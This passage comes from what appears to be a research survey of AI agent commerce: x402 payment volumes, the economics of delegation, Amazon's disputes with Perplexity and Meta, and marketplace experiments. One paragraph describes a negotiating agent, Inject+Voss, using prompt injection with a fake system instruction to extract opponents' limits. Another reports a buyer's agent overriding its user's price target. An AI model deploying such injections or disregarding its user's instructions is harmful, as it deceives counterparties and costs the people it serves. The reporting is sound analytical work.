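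Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they could not show to be fictitious. Some payments within a linked group may reflect real demand, because a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents would also fund them from one account. The lower figure includes only payments from outside a seller's own group to services listed in a public x402 catalogue. The true value could be lower, since a buyer and seller with no visible link may belong to the same person.

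Ordinary scripts can make x402 payments without any AI, so removing fake trade does not leave only payments by AI agents. Hodge (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of $52.7 million. Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The loose test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required months of activity and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller.

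Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, passed. These tests rest on a guess about how agents behave. An agent that buys the same weather report at the same price every morning would fail both, as Hodge acknowledges, and a script that calls several services at different prices could pass.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Web4 Agent Economy*. They counted 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth about $639,000, and described an active market with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. But they did not filter out fake trade, and a market with five sellers for every buyer is somewhat suspicious. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that fewer than 6% of the sellers that took a payment on Base in July took another in August. The median seller in August earned $2.50.

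Bitquery, another blockchain analytics company, found one wallet on Base that had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, starting in mid-July. At that rate, the wallet would have made nearly 5 million payments in the period that Jin and colleagues studied. If their data include these payments, one buyer and one seller account for about 40% of their active market.

The $2.6 billion in Bitquery's title covers every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, including many unrelated to it. One contract that moves money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the total.

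| Source | Period | Total | Narrower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | One 30-day period | $24 million, as reported by Bloomberg | $1.6 million, without trades between a party's own wallets |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025–June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million in independent trade |
| Hodge | From May 2025 | $52.7 million | $0.15–1.9 million from likely agents |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to August 2026 | $0.64 million | None |
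| Bitquery | August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million, without the contract that moves money between blockchains |

The highest estimate of independent x402 trade on Base over nine months roughly equals what agents spent through Stripe in one Black Friday weekend. Levine, of the investment firm a16z crypto, argues that companies are betting on what x402 could become. They may be right, but the payments so far are weak evidence for that.

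### Estimates of the agent economy

Broader estimates rely more on judgement than on records. PitchBook, which sells data on private companies to investors, estimates that agents do about 1% of the work they could do. That figure depends on a guess about how much work agents could do, and that amount rises with each new model. It's best read as an investor's estimate of room for growth, since 1% implies that the market could become a hundred times larger.

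Surveys of companies give much higher numbers because they include companies that are only experimenting with agents. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A firm where two employees tried an agent for a week could truthfully say yes. Anthropic's data on tool calls and Stripe's data on orders are narrower, but they count actions by agents.

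None of these sources estimates how much agents with different principals trade with each other. Experiments can count such deals because the organisers supply the agents on both sides, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. To count them, a payment company would need to know what software the buyer and the seller were each using, and at present it often knows neither.

### Papers and peer reviews

Some academic conferences publish both submissions and reviews, which makes them one of the few places where researchers can check both sides of an exchange for machine-written text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release.

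Their method estimates the share of AI text in the whole collection without judging any single review, by treating the collection as a mixture, (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text. The researchers measured how often certain words appear in reviews known to be written by humans and in reviews they had generated with a model, then found the value of α that best fitted the collection. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that people used the models to save time.

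By late 2025 the share seemed to be higher. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI text detector, checked all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It classified 21% of the reviews and 1% of the papers as fully AI-generated, and 9% of the papers as more than half AI text. The company has an interest in finding AI text, but false positives are unlikely to explain most of the flagged reviews. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, that would account for fewer than 760 of the roughly 15,900 it flagged.

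These figures allow a rough estimate of how many mostly machine-written papers also received a fully machine-written review. Each paper had about four reviews, so if AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 60% of papers received at least one. The overlap would then be about 5% of all papers, or roughly 1,000. The real number could be higher if AI use is more common among both authors and reviewers in some fields.

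Most of these cases are probably indirect interaction, in which a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot and submits what it writes. Some reviewers may have read the paper, made notes and asked a model to write them up, and detectors can't distinguish these reviews from ones the model wrote unaided. The difference matters for information quality because authors and editors treat several reviews as separate judgements, but two reviews that the same model wrote from the same paper may contain the same mistakes. Similarly, in hiring, one model can screen applications that another wrote.

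## Economic theory: why people and firms let agents deal with agents

People often gain by letting agents deal for them, but when both sides do so, both can end up worse off. Economists described most of these incentives in papers from 2025. Theory can show who gains from using an agent and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Since Muse and Dots arrived in 2026, researchers can check a few of the predictions.

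### When delegating pays

The basic argument is about transaction costs, the costs of using a market: finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side delivers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that these are often costs of human labour, and that agents could do much of this work very cheaply. A principal gains by delegating when:

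agent's cost + expected loss from its mistakes < cost of the principal's own time

Suppose a woman values her time at €20 an hour and would need two hours to compare dehumidifiers. An agent does it for €1, with a 5% chance of a bad choice that costs her €100. Delegating costs her €6 on average, against €40 for doing it herself. Choosing a house might take her 40 hours, or €800 of her time, but an agent with a 5% chance of making a €50,000 mistake would cost her €2,500 on average, so she should choose the house herself.

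That calculation assumes she makes no mistakes herself. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild complains that researchers often compare agents with near-perfect decision-makers instead of the people they would replace. If she would make the same €50,000 mistake 4% of the time, only the agent's extra percentage point counts against it. That is an expected loss of €500, which makes delegating look cheaper again.

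Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in high-stakes markets where they already hire human agents, such as property and recruitment. Rothschild finds this convincing for the early stages but thinks tiny, frequent trades, such as sales of pieces of content to machines for less than a cent, may matter more later. The evidence for either view is thin. Agent orders in Forter's data were worth more than twice as much as direct purchases, which slightly supports the first view. The x402 protocol suits tiny trades, but there has been little genuine trade on it so far.

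People can also delegate only part of a job. An agent that searches and then asks for approval has fewer ways to lose its user's money than one that pays. Rothschild wants researchers to judge these two roles separately. Shoppers already seem to distinguish them, since far more have used AI for shopping than trust it with a transaction.

The weak point of the delegation condition is that people can't see some of the losses. If an agent pays €15 too much for a dehumidifier, its user may never find out. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a user who is happy with a price but can't tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent favours sponsored products. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the more general problem that it is unclear what goals agents are optimising for. People who underestimate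 these losses will delegate too much.

Agents also do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Few people would phone 60 hotels to save €10, but an agent can write to all 60 for almost nothing, and each hotel then has another enquiry to answer.

### When the other side answers with agents

A hotel that receives many more enquiries has a reason to let an agent answer them, and it may also need one to bargain well. Shahidi and colleagues note that people tend to settle quickly because their time is scarce, while an agent can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months. In marketplace experiments, the side with the stronger agent has tended to get the better price.

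The hypothetical payoffs below show how this can go wrong. Each cell gives the buyer's gain in euros, then the seller's.

| | Seller negotiates in person | Seller uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer negotiates in person | 10, 10 | 7, 14 |
| Buyer uses an agent | 14, 7 | 9, 9 |

An agent saves its user €1 more than it costs, and gains the user another €3 from the other side if that side has no agent. If both sides use agents, neither gains the €3, and each pays an extra €2 for longer haggling and for checking the other agent's offers.

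The buyer does better with an agent whatever the seller does, getting 14 instead of 10 if the seller has no agent, and 9 instead of 7 if the seller has one. The seller faces the same choice, so both use agents and get 9 each, although each would get 10 if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the extra cost were below €1, both sides would be better off with agents than without. If it were above €4, a person facing an agent would do better to negotiate without one. More generally, if an agent saves *s*, wins *g* from a person and adds a cost *d* when both sides use one, both end up worse off when *s* < *d* < *s* + *g*.

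Hiring may already fit this pattern. Shahidi and colleagues cite research finding that help with writing applications significantly raised applicants' chances of being hired, so each applicant has a reason to use AI. But when customised cover letters take almost no effort to write, employers may receive so many that choosing the right candidate becomes harder. An employer with 1,000 applications instead of 100 has a strong reason to use a model to screen them.

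In shopping, the extra cost could come from sellers making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the early internet to eliminate price differences between shops because it made searching easy. Shahidi and colleagues say those differences largely persisted, and they think firms may respond to agents by obscuring prices in more elaborate ways. Computing power could also add to the cost. If more computing power helps an agent bargain, both sides may pay for more of it, and in a dispute over a fixed sum, each side's spending offsets the other's.

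Most online shops are not in this trap yet. Their prices are fixed, so a buyer's agent mainly saves time and the shop has little need for its own agent. The trap is more likely in hiring, rentals and business purchasing, where terms are negotiable.

### Why cheap text leads to more pages

A publisher gains by adding pages as long as the next page's expected revenue exceeds its cost. Suppose a freelancer writes a buying guide for $50, a language model writes one for $0.05, and advertising pays $2 per thousand visits. The freelancer's guide needs 25,000 visits to break even, and the model's needs 25. A guide on a topic with few readers, such as dehumidifiers for caravans, could then be worth publishing.

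Competition limits what each page earns. If all visits to dehumidifier guides are worth $5,000 in total and every guide gets an equal share, publishers can cover the cost of 100 guides if each costs $50 to produce, or 100,000 if each costs $0.05. The real increase in the number of guides would probably be much smaller, because search engines send most visitors to a few pages and the rest would earn almost nothing.

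Cheap writing also changes the incentive to check facts. If a model writes a guide for $0.05 and a person checks it for $20, the guide must earn $20.05 to break even, only 60% less than the original $50. Publishers who skip the check can profit from far more pages, unless errors drive visitors away. This implies that people will check a smaller share of published pages. The average page may not be less accurate, though, since a good model may make fewer mistakes than a hurried freelancer.

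Shahidi and colleagues make a similar argument about posts, messages and job applications. A personal message is valuable partly because it shows that someone bothered to write it, which is no longer true when agents send thousands. They suggest that social media platforms may charge for each post. A $1 fee would raise the cost of a $50 article by 2% and that of a five-cent article by 2,000%. But a publisher with its own website can avoid the fee, because there is no platform to collect it.

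Pages that depend on advertising lose income when agents read them instead of people, but sellers can still profit from being recommended. A manufacturer that makes $30 on each dehumidifier breaks even if 600 pages, costing five cents each, lead to one extra sale. This gives sellers a motive for generative engine optimization, the practice of writing or altering web content so that answer engines and agents choose it.

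### Why some sites block agents

Advertisers pay for views and clicks because they expect a person to be looking. An agent can also load and click an advertisement, and then the advertiser may pay for nothing. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes advertising as ill-suited to a web that agents use. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) goes further, claiming that agents don't consume promotional content. That seems too strong, because an agent reads whatever text is on the page, and Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to design pages that influence agents.

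A shop gains by admitting agents if the profit on extra sales exceeds the advertising income it loses plus the cost of serving the agents. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reported in September that Amazon had banned Muse and Shopify had welcomed it. This trade-off may explain the difference. Shopify provides software to shops and benefits when they sell more, while Amazon also sells advertising in its store and so has more income to lose by admitting agents.

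Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard it is to keep agents off a website by law. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant so that Amazon could identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

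Both Amazon and Perplexity made arguments about advertising. Amazon complained that it has to filter out AI-generated views before charging advertisers (EMARKETER, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's competing tools include Buy For Me, which lets people shop across other brands inside Amazon's app (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*).

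On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The appeals court soon put that order on hold and overturned it on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and that the judges decided the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

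This depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Perplexity compared this to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

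The ruling may not protect every agent. Cooley points out that a company whose own servers contact a shop could still be liable. This might matter for OpenAI's Dots, since each has its own cloud computer. The judges also did not decide claims that an agent breaches a site's terms of service.

Amazon has since turned to those terms. On September 10, the appeals court rejected its latest attempt to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). In the latest major step in the case, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's new approach as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

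Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. It didn't need to win in court to do so. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta had said that Muse couldn't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

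### Charging for access

Sites can also charge AI systems for access. In July 2025, Cloudflare announced a way for publishers to block AI crawlers, admit them free or charge them (*Introducing pay per crawl*). A publisher sets one price per request for its whole domain and can exempt particular crawlers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cloudflare's New Economic Model to Address AI Web Scraping*. Shahidi and colleagues compare the scheme to a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for costs they impose on others.

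The flat price could encourage the mass production of pages for crawlers when text costs little to produce. A crawler's operator pays as much for a filler page as for an article that took a month to report. If each request earned one cent, a page that cost five cents to produce would recover its cost after five requests.

Cloudflare now calls crawling a crude measure of value, because an AI system may cite a page thousands of times after one crawl, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Its *Making AI search smarter* describes trials of a replacement, Pay Per Use. One partner, Ceramic.ai, can pay publishers when their content appears in its search results. This should reduce the reward for pages that nobody uses. But the scheme pays for whatever page the search system selects, even if another page is more accurate.

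Publishers can charge only if they can refuse access. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reports that, starting September 15, Cloudflare plans to block training crawlers from pages with advertising unless the site's owner chose otherwise. But *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains that a crawler with several purposes gets the strictest applicable setting, so a publisher that chooses to block training would also block Googlebot and could lose visitors from Google's search results. Agents that pass for people in a user's own browser would avoid both the block and the charge.

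### Open and closed agent markets

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two kinds of market. In a "walled garden", a platform supplies agents but restricts which other agents they can deal with. In an open "web of agents", any agent can deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website. The paper's example of a walled garden is Meta, which launched free agents for businesses in March 2025 that only users of its own platforms could reach.

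A closed platform can screen out fraudulent agents, help people find good ones and perhaps insure users against mistakes. But someone might need separate agents for work and private life, and those agents couldn't coordinate. In his later comment, Rothschild favours openness because he thinks platforms keep their market power by making it hard for outside agents to communicate. He accepts that an open market would first need ways to ensure quality and safety.

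Shahidi and colleagues compare "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from site to site, with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors, and don't choose a side. A platform's agent may work better on its own site because it has access to more data, but it may steer users towards what the platform wants to sell. The comparison seems fair, though the chapter discloses that one of its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has an obvious interest in the question.

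Rothschild also predicted that agents that click through ordinary websites wouldn't last, because businesses would resist them. He expected users' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents instead. Amazon has resisted, but Muse, which clicks through ordinary websites, soon accounted for most of the agent orders that Forter detected. A few months of data aren't enough to tell whether the prediction was right, and it may still come true if more large shops follow Amazon.

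*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev et al., 2025) uses a different idea of openness, permeability, which is how easily effects pass between an economy of agents and the human one. If research agents trade computing time for credits that nobody can exchange for cash, a pricing error wastes credits, but if they pay in dollars from their owners' accounts, it costs the owners money. Permeability is separate from which agents a market admits. Even a market open to every firm's agents can use such credits, and a shop that bars outside agents can still let its own spend real money. Tomasev and colleagues want people to design the boundary between the two economies, and its safeguards, in advance. Muse and Dots already make purchases with their users' money.

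*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* treats payment as the main obstacle to open markets. It argues that the Semantic Web, an earlier attempt to make the web readable by machines, failed for lack of revenue to maintain its shared vocabularies. Protocols such as x402 now provide a way to pay, but the small volume of genuine trade on x402 suggests that a means of payment isn't enough.

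Hadfield and Koh argue that the outcome depends on the institutions people build around agents. Their concern about opaque goals applies to both open and closed markets. Even a customer who can choose among a hundred agents needs a way to find out which of them will act in her interest.

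## Marketplace experiments: agents buying from and selling to agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings in a one-week market. Its most worrying finding was that people may not notice that a weaker agent is getting them worse deals, even after they see the results. In experiments like this, researchers can count deals between agents and also change one thing at a time, such as the model or the order of the offers. Most of these experiments use invented goods and customers, so their results may not carry over to real markets.

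### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English on Slack. Nobody could step in once the market opened, even to approve a deal.

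Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The real market was one of the all-Opus copies. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. Employees learned which copy was real, and that the models differed, only after they had answered a survey.

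One of the items was a broken folding bicycle owned by Celine, and an employee called Rowan wanted a bike. In an all-Opus market, Rowan's agent said it could pay up to $100, which was probably a mistake, since a seller can use that information. Celine's agent asked for $75. Rowan's agent mentioned the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bike to Rowan, it got only $38. The stronger seller's agent therefore got Celine $27 more, at Rowan's expense.

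The typical effect was much smaller. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05.

For a lamp that two Haiku agents would trade at $20, Anthropic's estimates imply a price of $22.68 if only the seller switches to Opus, $17.55 if only the buyer does, and $20.23 if both do. The advantages almost cancel out when both switch, which fits the theoretical argument that each side's spending on a better bargainer offsets the other's.

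Opus users in the mixed markets also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users, and some of these deals may have come at Haiku users' expense. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly less than a quarter of the deals in all four markets (186 of 782). Anthropic warns that its price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation. The disadvantage of having Haiku was therefore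 hard to see, though a larger survey might show that some people notice it. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars.

The participants in Project Deal were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues, each using $100 of the company's money. Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, and strangers would have more reason to cheat. The company also has an interest in showing that its more expensive model gets better deals. Even so, Project Deal is unusually good evidence because the goods were real and Anthropic assigned the models at random.

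### A tournament of instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, instead kept the model the same and varied the instructions. They recruited 253 participants from more than 50 countries to compete by writing prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants could test drafts against other agents before submitting a final version, and each final agent then negotiated with every other one.

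This first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version since published in PNAS covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. With the chair, the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. A lease has several terms, so both sides can gain from a trade, such as a lower rent for a longer stay.

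GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. Dominant agents earned more per deal. Warm agents earned less per deal but reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall. For example, in 100 negotiations, a warm agent that closes 80 deals and gains $50 on each would make $4,000, while a cold agent that closes 60 and gains $60 on each would make $3,600.

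MIT Sloan's summary slightly overstates the results when it says that warm agents "consistently" did better than ruthless ones. The first version of the study reports higher earnings for warm agents only in negotiations with several terms to trade. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal (Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). And since participants chose their own style, those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

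Inject+Voss, the agent that did best at claiming value for itself, used prompt injection. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Once it knew the other side's limit, it answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a stock question from a book on negotiation. Its opponents, which were also agents, gave satisfaction ratings that put it in the bottom 4% of the field.

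The overall winner, NegoMate, used a long checklist instead. Before each negotiation, it worked through its goals, the importance of each term, the other side's likely priorities and the price at which it would walk away. It also had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting this plan. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of agents.

These were single negotiations over imaginary goods, so an agent that cheated lost no future business. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and newer ones may be harder to trick into revealing their limits.

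### Whether instructions or model strength matter more

Vaccaro and colleagues found that instructions made a large difference, while Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that instructions mattered much less than the model. People who asked their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell their items. They got about $6 more for the items they did sell, but almost all of this came from higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

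The two experiments tested different things. The tournament couldn't measure the effect of model strength because every agent used the same model. Anthropic assigned models at random, but not instructions. To study instructions, it compared people who asked for aggressive negotiation with people who didn't, using Claude to classify them from their interviews. One participant's instruction to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" is also much less developed than a prompt that a competitor has refined over several days.

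Project Deal was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect of instructions. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of roughly $4 either way. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved a buyer as much as $3, more than the $2.45 saved by using the stronger model.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied both the model and some of the instructions. In 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played a buyer and a supplier who had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest.

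A model's strength was a less reliable guide to which side got more of the gains. Among OpenAI's models, giving the buyer GPT-5-mini instead of the stronger GPT-5.2 cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, which is consistent with Project Deal. But Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, the lowest share among the three companies' top models. Project Deal couldn't have found this exception because Anthropic made both of the models in it.

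The biggest influence on the split was how much value a deal would lose with each round of delay, which was set in each agent's prompt. In bargaining theory, the side that loses less by waiting can hold out for more. These patience settings explained 90% of the variation in the split that the researchers deliberately created. That percentage depends on how widely they varied patience compared with everything else, so it doesn't measure how much prompts matter relative to models in general.

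| Source | Models | Instructions | What affected the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two, assigned at random | Each participant's own, from a short interview | Model strength; no clear effect of aggression |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | One for everybody | Each competitor's own, after testing | Instructions, since nothing else differed |
| Liang and Xu | Nine, from three companies | One common prompt with adjustable settings | Strength for avoiding losses; patience settings for the split |

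The results are compatible if vaguely asking an agent to be tough has little effect, but giving it a precise strategy or number can change a deal a lot. This seems the best reading for now, but nobody appears to have tested it directly by giving weak and strong models the same range of carefully written prompts.

The size of the model's advantage is also uncertain. In the retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more, compared with the 12% in Project Deal. The gap may be larger in Project Deal because second-hand goods have no standard price, which leaves more room for bargaining skill. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found no improvement in bargaining from better models.

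An agent that ignores instructions can cost its user far more than a few percent. In one of the Stanford negotiations, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the buyer's agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought it.

### Choosing among many sellers

An agent with many sellers to choose from also has to decide whom to contact and when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. The larger version of the market has 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, each represented by a language model. Customers' agents can search the market, send messages and pay, while businesses' agents answer questions and make proposals. In one part of the market, customers look for a restaurant that serves particular Mexican dishes and has features such as live music or parking,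 and in the other they hire contractors.

The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Value is twice the average price of the order. Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If an order costs $12 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $13 gives the customer a gain of $11. A restaurant that charges $10 but lacks the parking the customer required leaves the customer $10 worse off. Real diners would still get some value from a meal if they had to park down the street, so the formula overstates the loss from some mistakes.

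Asking questions is very useful in this market because search results don't show everything a customer needs to know. With an ordinary keyword search, the agents running on commercial models did better than a rule that always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When given the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

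Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. The GPT-5 result may understate that model's ability, since it ran with minimal reasoning.

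Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and the third rarely or never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, as it accepted the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%.

The bias towards the first proposal matters only if a later one would have been better. A related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list used identical competing businesses. If the proposals were also identical, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first and saved time. The losses from longer lists are better evidence of harm because those businesses did differ. The researchers suspect that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept whichever replies first.

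A marketplace could reduce this problem by collecting proposals for a minute and showing them together. The simulation can't show how sellers would respond to such a rule, because neither its agents nor its businesses learn from earlier sales. Real restaurants could invest in faster replies, and those that disappointed customers would get bad reviews.

More traders may not solve the problem either. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices. Prices in such a market should settle where supply equals demand, but they settled less well with AI traders than with people.

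Upgrading every agent doesn't guarantee a better result for the group. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, the more sophisticated groups overloaded the resource more often than a group that acted at random. With more room, they did better. These models weren't trading, so the result is only weak evidence about markets.

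### Page position and edited descriptions

A product's position on a shop's page can matter as much to an agent as its price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings from categories such as toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the positions, randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each choose a product.

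All three models favoured products in the top row, but each favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often.

The researchers converted these effects into prices with a model that gives each product a score. Being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score with Claude, and raising its price lowers the score by 1.623 for each unit of the price's natural logarithm. The price increase that exactly offsets a move to the top row is therefore:

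new price ÷ old price = e^(1.224 ÷ 1.623) ≈ 2.1

A seller that moved to the top row could charge about twice as much and still be as likely to make the sale. For Gemini, the seller could charge only 17% more.

For a product that Gemini would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised that rate to 42.6%, and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 7.9%. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain data list instead of a web page, so protocols that send agents data directly won't necessarily remove the bias.

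Allouah and colleagues then had a second model, working for the seller, rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer's agent. They showed it the page and each product's share of sales, and told it not to invent features. The new descriptions raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

The effects varied widely around the averages. Only 6 of the 24 combinations of product and model showed a statistically significant change, though chance alone would produce about one. Some of the six gains were large, such as 23.6 percentage points for an iPhone cover with Gemini. A seller could therefore try several descriptions and keep whichever worked. If every seller did this, the gains might largely cancel out, since the shares add up to 100%. The experiment changed only one seller's text, so it didn't test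 this.

This mock shop omits much of real shopping, including product pages and a seller to question. In the main tests, the agent also had no information about what its user wanted. Position would affect the agent's choice less if the user had a firm budget or a favourite brand.

Newer models still show these biases, though the details change. In a later poster on the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report similar patterns for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit, found that shopping agents still strongly favour options they see first. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests agents that book travel and similar services, treats this bias as a problem to rule out before measuring anything else. If a model's choice changes with the order of the options, it can't show which hotel the model prefers. Even a routine update can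 matter to sellers, since one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row and the next favoured the top.

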